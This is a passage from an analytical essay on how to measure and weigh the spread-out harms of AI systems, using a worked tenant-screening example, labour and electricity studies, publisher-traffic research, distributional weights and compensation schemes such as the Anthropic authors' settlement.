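Incident databases do include many people who never used the system. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, read reports of 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, sound or video. For each incident, two researchers recorded who was harmed, the kind of harm and what had gone wrong. Most incidents hurt people or organisations that hadn't used the AI, such as a woman whose face appeared in fake pornography, or a magazine that closed its submissions page because it received so many machine-written stories. In 198 cases, somebody had used the AI maliciously.

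Li and colleagues conclude that people who choose to use generative AI benefit from it with relatively little risk, while most of the harm falls on people who didn't choose to use it. But an earlier study of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues found that most of the harm fell on the person using the system. Li's team thinks the results differ because the earlier study covered all kinds of AI. That is plausible, but the earlier team also had language models do the sorting, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

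A category's share of incidents can also differ from its share of harm, because a fake video that misleads a million voters and a single fraudulent phone call each count as one incident. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. They warn that deepfakes and other sensational cases probably get too much coverage.

The biggest gap in both databases is slow losses, because both define an incident as a single event and one also requires it to be sudden. If a newspaper wrote about a family in a hostel after a landlord's software rejected them, the case might be recorded. If 100,000 applicants each lost £5 of time, the loss would never be recorded, because nothing newsworthy happens on any particular day. An assessor can use these databases to learn what kinds of harm occur, but needs other evidence to find out how common they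 are.

### What an average conceals

An assessor who measures losses directly can still miss the people who lose most. In the tenant-screening example, the 100,000 applicants lose £3.5m in total, a mean of £35 each. But 99,000 of them lose £5 each, and the other 1,000 lose £3,005 each.

Suppose the assessor surveys 200 applicants at random and multiplies their average loss by 100,000. On average, two of the 200 will be people the system wrongly rejected, but the number varies by chance, and the estimated total loss varies with it.

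| Wrongly rejected people in the sample | Chance | Estimated loss to all applicants | Estimated net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | £0.5m | +£5.0m |
| 1 | 27% | £2.0m | +£3.5m |
| 2 | 27% | £3.5m | +£2.0m |
| 3 | 18% | £5.0m | +£0.5m |
| 4 or more | 14% | £6.5m or more | −£1.0m or worse |

The last column treats the landlords' £6.0m and the councils' £0.5m as known. About one survey in eight would find no serious losses, and about one in seven would find that the system does more harm than good. A real survey would probably do worse, because a family that has moved between temporary rooms is harder to reach than one that got the flat.

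A better method is to find the rare group first, with the same kind of recheck that an assessor would use to recruit a panel. Suppose the system rejects 20,000 applicants altogether, and staff recheck 1,000 of these rejections and find 50 people they would have accepted. That suggests that 5% of rejections, or about 1,000, are wrong. The assessor interviews those 50 people and 150 other applicants, which is still only 200 interviews, and then gives each group its true share of the population:

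Mean loss = (1% × £3,005) + (99% × £5) = £35

The mean is the same but much more reliable. Allowing for chance in the recheck, the true number of wrongful rejections is probably between about 730 and 1,270. With the other figures fixed, the net benefit is then between £1.2m and £2.8m, so the assessor can be fairly confident that it is positive. The assessor also knows that a small group bears most of the loss, which the £35 figure could not show.

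### Comparing subgroups

Subgroup analysis means measuring each group's gains and losses separately. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 applicants have foreign documents, and the system wrongly rejects 300 of them and 700 of the rest. The overall rate of wrongful rejection is 1%, but it is 3% for applicants with foreign documents and about 0.8% for the others.

Two groups could have the same rate of wrongful rejection while one loses far more each time. A student who can stay with her parents might lose £500, and a father who has to pay for a hotel near his children's school might lose £6,000. A fairness test that compares only error rates would not detect this difference.

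An assessor who compares enough groups is likely to find differences that are due only to chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual test of statistical significance. The assessor should choose the groups before looking at the results, using the stakeholder map and the causal diagram. An unexpected difference is worth testing on new data.

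In a small group, an absence of recorded errors is weak evidence of safety. Suppose only 50 applicants in a year use wheelchairs, and each has a 3% chance of being wrongly rejected, three times the average. The chance that the system wrongly rejects none of them that year is still about 22%. Instead of relying on the records, the assessor could run test applications through the software, changing only the details that relate to disability.

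### Reporting the largest losses

Subgroups help only if the assessor has thought of the right ones. A second safeguard is to line people up by how much they lose, whoever they are, and report what happens at the far end, which statisticians call the tail. For all applicants in the example, the figures would be:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean loss | £35 |
| Median loss | £5 |
| Loss at the 95th percentile | £5 |
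| Mean loss among the worst-off 1% | £3,005 |
| Share of the total that falls on the worst-off 1% | 86% |

The median and the 95th percentile don't show how large the worst losses are, because each gives the loss at one point in the distribution and ignores the size of any loss beyond it. The mean loss among the worst-off 1% includes every loss in that group.

The £3,000 loss in the tail is also an average, so it may hide a smaller group with much larger losses. It could describe 1,000 people who each lose about £3,000, or 900 who lose £1,000 and 100 who lose £21,000, perhaps because they lost a job as well as a flat. The total is the same, but the second case is much more alarming, and a handful of interviews could easily miss it.

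The Gini index, which economists normally use for incomes, measures the unevenness with one number. It is 0 if everyone loses the same amount and approaches 1 if one person bears the whole loss. For applicants in the example, it is 0.85. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) adapts the index to incident reports, where people can often rank harms by severity but can't price them, and finds that political and physical harms are the most concentrated. The adapted index describes how reports of each kind of harm cluster at certain levels of severity, but not how a loss is divided among people. It can therefore help decide which harms to tackle first, but it can't identify who bears the largest losses.

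### Multiplying small losses

Diffuse losses need the reverse treatment, because the figure for each person is accurate but looks too small to matter until the assessor multiplies it by the number of people. Asking applicants how long the extra forms took is unlikely to help, since few people remember twenty minutes of typing, but the assessor can measure the time from the software's logs. If the forms take 20 minutes and an hour of an applicant's time is worth £15, each applicant loses £5, as in the example.

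Multiplying a loss by the number of people affected also multiplies any error in the estimate. If the forms really cost each applicant £25 in time, the total would be £2.5m and the system's whole net benefit would disappear. An estimate can easily be wrong by £20 per person, for example if it leaves out the time applicants spend finding old payslips and chasing a former landlord for a reference. Measuring a tiny loss to 100,000 people therefore often deserves more effort than measuring a large loss to five.

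Assessing one system at a time can also hide losses that are spread across several systems. If a tenant applies for ten flats through ten different systems and loses £5 on each application, the tenant loses £50, but each system's seller will report a loss of only £5.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

US employment figures show how an average can hide a group of workers who lost out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

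Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. Older workers had no comparable gap. The total barely moved because this age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. In July 2026, Nela Richardson of ADP Research reported that employment in highly exposed occupations had shrunk by 0.2% over the year to June, while employment in the least exposed had grown by 0.6%. Those two figures don't show what happened to young workers in exposed jobs, such as 23-year-old programmers.

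Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. This loss is unusually hard to record because, although a company knows whom it made redundant, neither the company nor the graduates know who would have been hired without AI.

Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Exposed and unexposed occupations already followed somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) discusses rival explanations, including a weaker economy and a general hiring slowdown, which affects first-time job seekers most, regardless of technology.

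Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Young people's employment fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation went to college halves that gap to about nine points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to eight points, and it is no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about three, so the data are compatible with the full original gap as well as with none. Adjusting for education may also remove part of what the researchers want to measure, if AI mainly replaces the knowledge that colleges teach. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

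Remote work seems a weaker alternative explanation for the apparent effect of AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research by Lambert and Schindler in which that effect shrinks considerably after accounting for working from home. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap fell only from 18 points to 15.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. According to *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, researchers have found falls in young people's employment or hiring in Sweden as well as the US. A study of job advertisements in 110 economies found that advertisements for exposed occupations declined, but not clearly more for junior posts than senior ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes studies from Denmark and the US that found no discernible effect on total employment, and one from the UK that found highly exposed firms slowed their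 hiring, particularly of juniors. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) found no clear link between an industry's exposure and its payroll up to early 2026, but notes that a slow effect would look the same as no effect at this stage.

Young people in exposed occupations seem to have fallen behind, and AI is probably responsible for some of it. A missing job in software doesn't necessarily leave someone unemployed, since many of those who weren't hired will have found other work. Measuring their losses would require following individuals for years and comparing their earnings with what they would otherwise have been. Until that is done, an assessor can report the range and list the group separately, because combining it with the 6% growth in total employment would hide its losses.

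### Households paying for electricity

Data centres seem to have lowered the average American household's electricity rates so far, though they may well raise them in future. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that each 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity cut household rates by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. For the average customer, growth since 2019 would have reduced rates by about 6%. A power grid has large fixed costs, and a big new customer can lower everyone's rates by sharing those costs, as long as the grid has spare capacity.

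Comparing states directly could mislead, because data-centre companies may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of motorway that a 1947 federal plan had assigned to each state, which affects where data centres go but not, by itself, what electricity costs. They adjusted for population and the size of the economy. The statistical link between the old plan and today's data centres is fairly weak, but a test designed for weak links clearly ruled out a price rise. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its money from electricity companies, though others can inspect their method.

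They also caution that supply constraints could reverse the result. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled such a case. They placed 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas, totalling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, at their reported locations on a model of the state's grid and calculated the cheapest way of supplying them. Household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour between May and October. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents, depending on which year's weather they used.

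This is a typical diffuse loss. A household that used 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $16 more a month, or $98 over the season. Ten million such households would together pay nearly $1bn more, part of which would be a transfer to power companies.

The two studies are compatible, because one measures a period when most grids had spare capacity and the other models a future in which parts of one grid do not. The dispute is about which better describes the coming years. Companies may never build some of the projects they have announced, but the increase doesn't shrink in proportion. Higher wholesale prices account for 1.12 of the 1.64 cents, and would still add 0.71 cents with only half of the announced demand. Planning matters at least as much. If companies could build gas power stations beside the data centres, the total increase would be 0.92 cents, though the neighbours might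 then face more air pollution.

It also matters which costs a company offers to cover. New power lines account for only 32% of the increase that Zhou and colleagues found, so a data-centre owner that paid for all of them would still leave households with about two thirds of the increase.

Statewide averages hide losses that fall on households in particular places. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarises a review of Virginia, which found that data centres were paying their full share of current costs. The review also projected that meeting future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to the costs of a typical household supplied by one company, Dominion Energy.

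Some losses don't appear in electricity bills. Marciniak also describes how, from 2022, some housing developments in West London faced a possible wait until 2037 for an electricity connection. A cluster of data centres had helped use up the local grid's capacity, along with population growth and other new demand. A study of electricity prices can't measure the loss to people who would have lived in those homes and are paying rent elsewhere.

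### Publishers losing search traffic

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written answers that appear above the usual search results. Publishers say the answers take readers from the sites whose work they summarise, while Google says they make people search more and send them to useful pages. According to the trade site PPC Land, Google dismissed earlier studies, saying they used the wrong time frames and unrepresentative searches.

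Agarwal and Sen (2026) answered much of that objection with a randomised experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop Chrome and had them install an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. The extension silently removed the overviews for one group and changed nothing for another. A third, more exploratory group got Google's conversational search instead.

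Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when they saw it, a drop of 38%. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the drop at 39.8%. People didn't search more often to make up for the lost clicks, and their clicks on advertisements didn't change. People who clicked stayed on the sites for about as long in both groups, although Google has argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality.

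The effect on a whole site can be much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, before and after Google introduced overviews in the US in May 2024. Germany and France didn't have overviews by default until later. Search visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the other versions, or around 100 million visits a month. The effect was probably larger where people saw an overview, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US and Google showed overviews on only some searches.

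An average across publishers also hides differences between them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research in which Reddit, a discussion site that overviews often link to, gained comments and commenters after the change. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that news publishers that blocked AI companies' software from reading their sites lost traffic overall, perhaps because fewer AI answers then mentioned them. A publisher may therefore lose readers whether it allows AI companies to summarise its work or refuses.

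None of these studies measures lost income, which varies by site. Wikipedia carries no advertising, while a local newspaper might lose a subscriber who would have stayed for ten years. An assessor would need revenue figures from publishers of different sizes, and would still have to decide how much of the loss to treat as ordinary competition.

The gain to searchers is also disputed. Agarwal and Sen found that people were just as satisfied with their searches when the extension hid the overviews, and concluded that publishers lose traffic without any measurable benefit to users. But a survey at the end of two weeks could easily miss a saving of five seconds a search. That saving would total about 1.4 million hours over a billion searches, and an assessor who adds up small losses has to count small gains the same way.

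## Adding gains and losses: compensation and distributional weights

An assessor who has measured everyone's gains and losses still has to decide how to add them up. The usual method counts every pound equally, which gives the tenant-screening system a net benefit of £2.0m. If a pound counts for more when a poorer person loses it, the same measurements can add up to a large net loss.

### The case for counting every pound equally

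The Kaldor–Hicks test grew out of a dispute about whether economists could recommend any policy that hurt somebody. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can scientifically compare one person's satisfaction with another's. On this view, an economist couldn't show that Britain was right to repeal its tariffs on grain in 1846, because the repeal hurt landowners. Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists didn't need to make the comparison. If repeal raised the country's total income, the government could compensate the landowners and still leave others better off. Economists could recommend repeal on that ground and leave politicians to decide whether to compensate the landowners.

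Hicks added in 1941 that if a society kept making changes that passed the test, almost everyone would probably be better off in the long run, because people who lost from one change would gain from others. That is plausible only if different people lose each time. Suppose ten AI systems each wrongly reject 1% of applicants, and each wrongful rejection costs the applicant £3,000. If the errors are independent, about 10% of people are wrongly rejected at least once, and fewer than one in 200 more than once. If all ten systems rely on the same faulty records, the same 1% could lose £30,000 each.

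Later defenders of unweighted sums would leave redistribution to taxes. The best-known version of this argument is Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). A legal rule that takes more from people as they earn more discourages work, just as an income tax does, but it also serves its original purpose less well. In the tenant-screening example, banning the software would protect the losers but give up a net gain of £2.0m a year. If the government instead taxed landlords £4.0m and paid it to the losers, landlords would still be £2.0m better off and nobody would be worse off.

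Compensation through the tax system works only if the money reaches the people who lost out. A tax office has records of people's incomes, but not of whether software wrongly rejected them for a flat. If the government spread £3.0m across a million low-income households, each would get £3, including those that had lost £3,000. A company also can't defend its product by pointing to a tax that no legislature has passed.

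Unweighted sums are little help in judging taxes, because moving money from one group to another leaves the total unchanged, apart from side effects. Speck (2026) reports in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant want tax and transfer rules exempted from the cost-benefit analysis that the White House requires. Equitable Growth (2023), an American research and advocacy organisation, gives the example of a 2019 government proposal to restrict who could get food aid. The government's analysis recorded billions of dollars in cuts only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government, so the main comparison of costs and benefits left out what families would lose.

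### Objections to the Kaldor–Hicks test

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that the compensation test is either redundant or unconvincing, because it doesn't require the gainers to compensate the losers. If they do, nobody is worse off, and we don't need the test to see that the change is an improvement. If they don't, it is hard to see why the fact that they could have should matter to the people who lost. A defender can fairly answer that the test shows whether there is a surplus to share, which is worth knowing even if nobody shares it.

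Another objection is that willingness to pay depends on wealth. Suppose a well-off applicant would pay £10,000 to avoid two months in a hostel, and a poor applicant, who would hate it just as much, could pay only £1,000. A developer can choose between software that wrongly rejects 1,000 poor applicants and software that wrongly rejects 200 well-off ones. The first causes £1m of losses and the second £2m, so the first comes out better in an unweighted sum, even though it puts five times as many people in hostels.

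Using one standard value for everybody reduces this problem. The time lost in the tenant-screening example is valued at £15 an hour for every applicant, whatever they earn. An assessor who also applied distributional weights to that figure would correct for income twice.

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found a more technical fault in Kaldor's version of the test, which is that a change and its reversal can both pass. Suppose a landlord is choosing between two plans for a building with two tenants, Ann and Bob. Plan A provides two parking spaces and one storage room, and Plan B provides one parking space and two storage rooms. Ann values a storage room at 3 points and a parking space at 2, while Bob values a parking space at 3 and a storage room at 2.

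| | What Ann gets | What Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Parking (2) | Parking and storage (5) |
| Plan B | Parking and storage (5) | Storage (2) |
| Plan B, if Ann gives Bob her parking space | Storage (3) | Parking and storage (5) |
| Plan A, if Bob gives Ann his storage room | Parking and storage (5) | Parking (3) |

Moving from Plan A to Plan B helps Ann and hurts Bob. The move passes the compensation test because Ann could give Bob her parking space, which would bring him back to 5 points and leave her with 3, compared with 2 under Plan A. But once the landlord has adopted Plan B, moving back to Plan A also passes, because Bob could compensate Ann with his storage room and still be better off than under Plan B.

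Scitovsky proposed that a change should pass only if its reversal fails the same test. Under that rule neither plan beats the other, so the landlord needs some other reason to choose. Even this stricter rule can rank three or more options inconsistently.

This problem can't arise in the tenant-screening example as long as the money values stay fixed. Scrapping the system would cost landlords £6.0m and save everyone else £4.0m, so the reversal would fail the compensation test. The problem is more serious for claims about AI and the whole economy, because a large enough change alters prices and incomes, and therefore how much people value what they gain or lose.

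### How distributional weights work

A distributional weight adjusts for the fact that an extra pound usually matters less to a richer person. The standard formula is:

w = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

A person on the reference income has a weight of 1. The elasticity of the marginal utility of income, written η (eta), measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. If η is 0, every pound counts equally. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth 50% less to someone with twice the income, and if η is 1.3, it is worth about 59% less.

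Suppose landlords have incomes of £60,000 and wrongly rejected applicants £15,000. The reference income is £30,000, which is also the income of everyone else who pays, including the taxpayers who fund the councils. With η at 1.3, the weights are 0.5^1.3 = 0.41 for landlords and 2^1.3 = 2.46 for rejected applicants.

| Who gains or loses | Income | Unweighted | Weight | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
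| Landlords | £60,000 | +£6.0m | 0.41 | +£2.44m |
| Applicants wrongly rejected | £15,000 | −£3.0m | 2.46 | −£7.39m |
| All applicants, in time | £30,000 | −£0.5m | 1 | −£0.50m |
| Councils | £30,000 | −£0.5m | 1 | −£0.50m |
| Everyone together | | +£2.0m | | −£5.95m |

The net benefit of £2.0m becomes a net loss of about £5.9m. The system's effects are unchanged, but each pound a rejected applicant loses now counts about six times as much as a pound a landlord saves.

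| η | Weighted total |
|---|---|
| 0 | +£2.0m |
| 0.33 | About zero |
| 0.5 | −£1.0m |
| 1.0 | −£4.0m |
| 1.3 | −£5.95m |
| 1.5 | −£7.4m |

Researchers disagree about η, but their estimates are mostly well above 0.33. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting cites one estimate of 1.3 and another of 1.5. The Treasury uses 1.0 when it discounts future effects and 1.3 when it weights present ones, though both numbers measure how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. With any of these figures, the tenant-screening system has a net loss. A seller defending the system would do better to question the incomes, or who receives the savings, than to dispute η.

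The savings may not stay with landlords. Suppose competition forces landlords to pass half of their £6.0m on to tenants through lower rents. This transfer doesn't change the unweighted total, but it does change the weighted one. If those tenants have incomes of £30,000, the weighted total improves to −£4.2m. If they have incomes of £15,000, it rises to about +£0.2m, because their gain is as large as the rejected applicants' loss and has the same weight.

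The economist Arnold Harberger objected in 1978 that weights can also justify very wasteful ways of helping people. With η at 1.3, taking £6 from a landlord to give £1 to a rejected applicant would count as an improvement even if the other £5 vanished. Ordinary taxes and benefits waste far less. This is a good reason to look for a cheaper way to help before rejecting a system on its weighted total, but not to ignore the weights when nobody is going to provide that help.

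The size of a weighted total depends on the reference income. With a reference income of £15,000 instead of £30,000, the tenant-screening total would be about −£2.4m instead of −£5.95m. The sign and the ranking of options would stay the same, but an assessor shouldn't compare the weighted total with the ordinary cost of a repair or a refund.

### Losses too large for one weight

The formula is accurate only for small changes, because it uses the person's income before the loss. An applicant on £15,000 who loses £3,000 loses a fifth of a year's income. The first pound has a weight of 2.46, but by the last pound the applicant is down to £12,000 and the weight has risen to 3.29. The assessor should use the whole range of weights:

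Weighted loss = £30,000 ÷ 0.3 × [(30 ÷ 12)^0.3 − (30 ÷ 15)^0.3] ≈ £8,520

In this formula, 0.3 is η − 1, and the two brackets contain the applicant's income after and before the loss. Using the starting weight alone gives only £7,390. Across 1,000 applicants, the correction increases the weighted loss by about £1.1m and brings the system's total to about −£7.1m.

The starting weight, by contrast, overvalues large gains. The £60 saved on one application is tiny beside a landlord's income, but a landlord who handled 1,000 applications would save £60,000, doubling their income. The starting weight would value that saving at about £24,400, while the full calculation would value it at about £15,250.

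Robinson and colleagues mention social-welfare functions as an alternative to weights. An assessor using one estimates each person's wellbeing with and without the system, then combines the results. This method handles large changes properly, but it requires data on each person's income and loss, not just a group average. It also assumes that the loss reduces what a person has to live on that year. Someone with savings can spread a £3,000 loss over several years, while someone already in debt may be hurt more than the formula implies.

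### Official guidance in Britain and the US

British appraisers may use weights but usually don't have to. To calculate a weight under *The Green Book*, they divide the national median income by the median income of the affected group and raise the result to the power of η, which is set at 1.3. They first adjust incomes for household size, because £30,000 goes further for a single person than for a family of four. They must show the weighted results beside the unweighted ones, and they may test how far uncertainty about incomes changes the answer.

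Using a group's median income to set its weight can understate the weighted loss. If half the rejected applicants had incomes of £10,000 and half had incomes of £20,000, the median would still be £15,000. But their weights would be 4.17 and 1.69, and their weighted loss would be £8.8m instead of £7.4m.

The February 2026 edition of the Green Book repeats the importance of distributional and spatial analysis but adds no major new guidance, according to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*. The harder problem is applying the existing guidance. In *Distribution Incidence Research*, a report for the UK's Department for Transport, Batley (2026) finds the arguments for distributional weights persuasive but says governments rarely use them in official work, and never in transport. Few British transport models divide travellers by income, and the available income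 data are too coarse. It is also hard to tell who finally benefits, because a faster train can raise rents near the station and leave landowners with much of the gain.

The department had considered weighting journeys by purpose, distance and type of transport to work around the lack of data. The report favours weights for actual income groups, because rich and poor people make many of the same kinds of journey. An assessor of tenant screening would have the same problem if they used a flat's rent to guess an applicant's income.

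In November 2023, the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on analysing the effects of regulations. The revision gave agencies the option of using weights based on the marginal utility of income, as *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes. It suggested an η of 1.4, which would put the tenant-screening total at about −£6.6m. Agencies had to follow the revised circular for proposed rules from March 2024. In early 2025 the Trump administration withdrew it and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

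In April 2025 the budget office also restored the 1992 version of its companion guidance on federal spending (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The 2003 circular still tells agencies to describe separately how costs and benefits fall on different groups. But *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) points out that agencies often left that out even before the changes. Robinson thinks agencies also need data, training and money, so restoring the 2023 wording alone wouldn't get the analysis done.

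### What actual compensation requires

A negative weighted total doesn't mean that landlords have to give up the software. If they compensated everyone else in full and kept the remaining £2.0m, the weighted total would be about +£0.8m, and it would be positive for any value of η.

To pay compensation, somebody has to identify the losers, find a payer and measure each loss. The wrongly rejected applicants are hard to identify because they look like the other 19,000 people the system rejected. If a manual check costs £10, checking all 20,000 rejections would cost £0.2m, which the £2.0m surplus could cover. But a landlord who checked each rejection before sending it could avoid most of the harm and would have much less to compensate.

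A flat payment is cheap to run but can undercompensate the people who lose most. Suppose 900 of the rejected applicants lose £1,000 each and the other 100 lose £21,000 each. Paying everyone £3,000 would cost as much as the total loss, but the 900 would each get £2,000 too much and the 100 would each still be £18,000 short. Asking for receipts would fix this only for people who kept them.

Sending 100,000 small payments to cover the £5 losses could cost more than the payments are worth. Shortening the forms would be simpler. The councils are the easiest to pay because they know what they spent on rooms, but someone would have to tell them which families the software rejected.

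### Help for workers who lost jobs to trade

The US started Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs because of imports. It offered retraining and extra months of income support. Workers, a union or an employer had to apply, and government investigators decided whether imports had contributed enough to the job losses. Congress let the programme lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped approving new groups of workers.

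Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few of those who lost. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared parts of the US that faced different levels of competition from Chinese imports. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per resident. Only about 23 cents of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, and much more came from medical, disability and retirement programmes.

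The programme seems to have helped many of the workers it did reach. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose applications went to strict ones. Workers who got retraining earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though their yearly advantage had faded by the end. An official evaluation in 2012 had instead found that participants earned less than similar unemployed workers after four years. Hyman's comparison is more convincing, because workers with the worst prospects may have been the most likely to enrol, which would make the programme look bad in a simple comparison.

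The programme left out self-employed people, shops that lost customers when a factory closed, and workers replaced by machines rather than imports. The European Union's equivalent fund has covered redundancies caused by automation since 2021, but normally only when at least 200 people lose their work. Neither scheme would help a graduate whom a software company never hired, because the graduate was not made redundant.

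### Anthropic's settlement with authors

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. The court held that training its models on the books was fair use, as Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. But Anthropic had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, and the authors could still pursue a claim over those downloads. In September 2025 the company agreed to settle that claim for $1.5bn, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, before legal fees. Authors often have to share the payment with their publishers.

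This case met all three conditions unusually well. The downloaded files and the US copyright register identified the works, and Anthropic had plenty of money. Copyright owners who had registered in time did not have to prove lost sales, because US law lets a court award them between $750 and $150,000 for each work infringed, depending on the circumstances. The settlement therefore reflects what Anthropic risked losing in court more than what any author had lost.

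Anthropic's settlement left out many writers. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books, many of them duplicates, but the settlement covered only books with a standard identification number and a timely US registration. That excluded many foreign and self-published authors. Writers whose books Anthropic had bought and scanned got nothing from it, nor did people whose writing came from ordinary websites. It also wasn't meant to compensate a copywriter who lost clients to a chatbot, because Anthropic wasn't paying for harm caused by AI competition.

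### Proposals to tax AI

A tax can raise money for people who couldn't win a lawsuit. Faivre and Cen describe several American proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of stock to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposes a fund, paid for by technology companies, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. In Virginia, lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use.

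Faivre and Cen think taxes can discourage harm, share gains and pay for regulators, but they warn that the revenue will go to the people harmed only if a legislature reserves it for them. Companies may also pass the tax on to customers or move their computers somewhere cheaper.

The tenant-screening example shows how much it matters who receives the money. A tax of £40 per application would raise £4.0m, as much as everyone except the landlords loses in total. If the government spent it on people with average incomes, the weighted total would still be about −£3.6m, because the rejected applicants would be no better off. If the government paid it to the losers in proportion to their losses, the total would be +£0.8m.

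The choice of what to tax also affects behaviour. A landlord who pays £40 on every application saves nothing by making fewer mistakes. A charge of £3,500 for each wrongful rejection, which covers the applicant's loss and the average cost to councils, would give landlords a strong reason to check. But somebody would first have to find the wrongful rejections, which is harder than counting applications.

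Faivre and Cen see the same difficulty with creative work. Meters already record a data centre's electricity use, but there is no comparable measure of how much a particular illustrator's work contributed to a model. They suggest tax credits for companies that pay creators, and point out that the design of the credit would affect who gets paid. A credit based on the total amount paid would encourage large licensing deals, while one based on the number of creators paid would encourage many small payments. An illustrator with no agent would probably do better under the second. They also consider harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy poor candidates for taxation.

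Some proposals would instead share AI's gains with everybody. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) models how productive AI would have to be to fund payments worth 11% of US national income. If the public captured about 15% of the income that AI generates for its owners, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive at the tasks it automates as automation was before AI. If the public captured a third, 3.2 times would be enough. For payments worth 5% of national income, the figures fall to 3.3 and 1.9. The model assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work, and it doesn't address who should receive the money.

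Equal payments would reach people whom every targeted scheme misses, including the graduate and the unregistered author, and nobody would have to prove that AI caused their loss. But they would compensate people very unevenly. A translator who lost £20,000 a year in fees would get the same payment as the client who saved £18,000 by replacing her.

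## When many small gains cannot justify a large loss

Distributional weights make a poor person's loss count for more, but enough small gains can still outweigh it. With η at 1.3 and the incomes in the tenant-screening example, an applicant's £3,000 loss counts as about £8,520 and a landlord's £60 saving as about £24. If 360 landlords each save £60, the weighted total is positive, no matter how miserable the applicant is during the weeks in temporary rooms.

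Many philosophers object to aggregation, which means adding gains and losses across different people to reach one verdict. They think some losses are too serious for any number of trivial gains to outweigh.

### The argument against adding

The argument has four premises:

1. One person can sensibly accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain, because the same person gets both.
2. When one person loses and others gain, nobody gets both. The loser can therefore ask what any other individual would have suffered instead.
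3. Someone who would have missed only a trivial gain has no good answer to a person who suffers a serious loss.
4. More people with trivial gains don't give any one of them a better answer.

If all four are true, no number of trivial gains can justify the serious loss.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of the first two premises. He argued that producing "a greater good in the aggregate" is not enough to make hardship for some people just. Utilitarians disagree, because they think the right choice is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Rawls thought people most naturally become utilitarians by applying one person's reasoning to a whole society. A patient accepts an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, and a utilitarian lets society trade one person's pain for another's relief in the same way. Rawls objected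 that this treats many people as if they were one, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

That is a good objection to one route to utilitarianism, but it doesn't prove that adding up different people's gains and losses is always wrong. Rawls accepted that people choosing principles together might still pick the utilitarian one, though he argued that they wouldn't.

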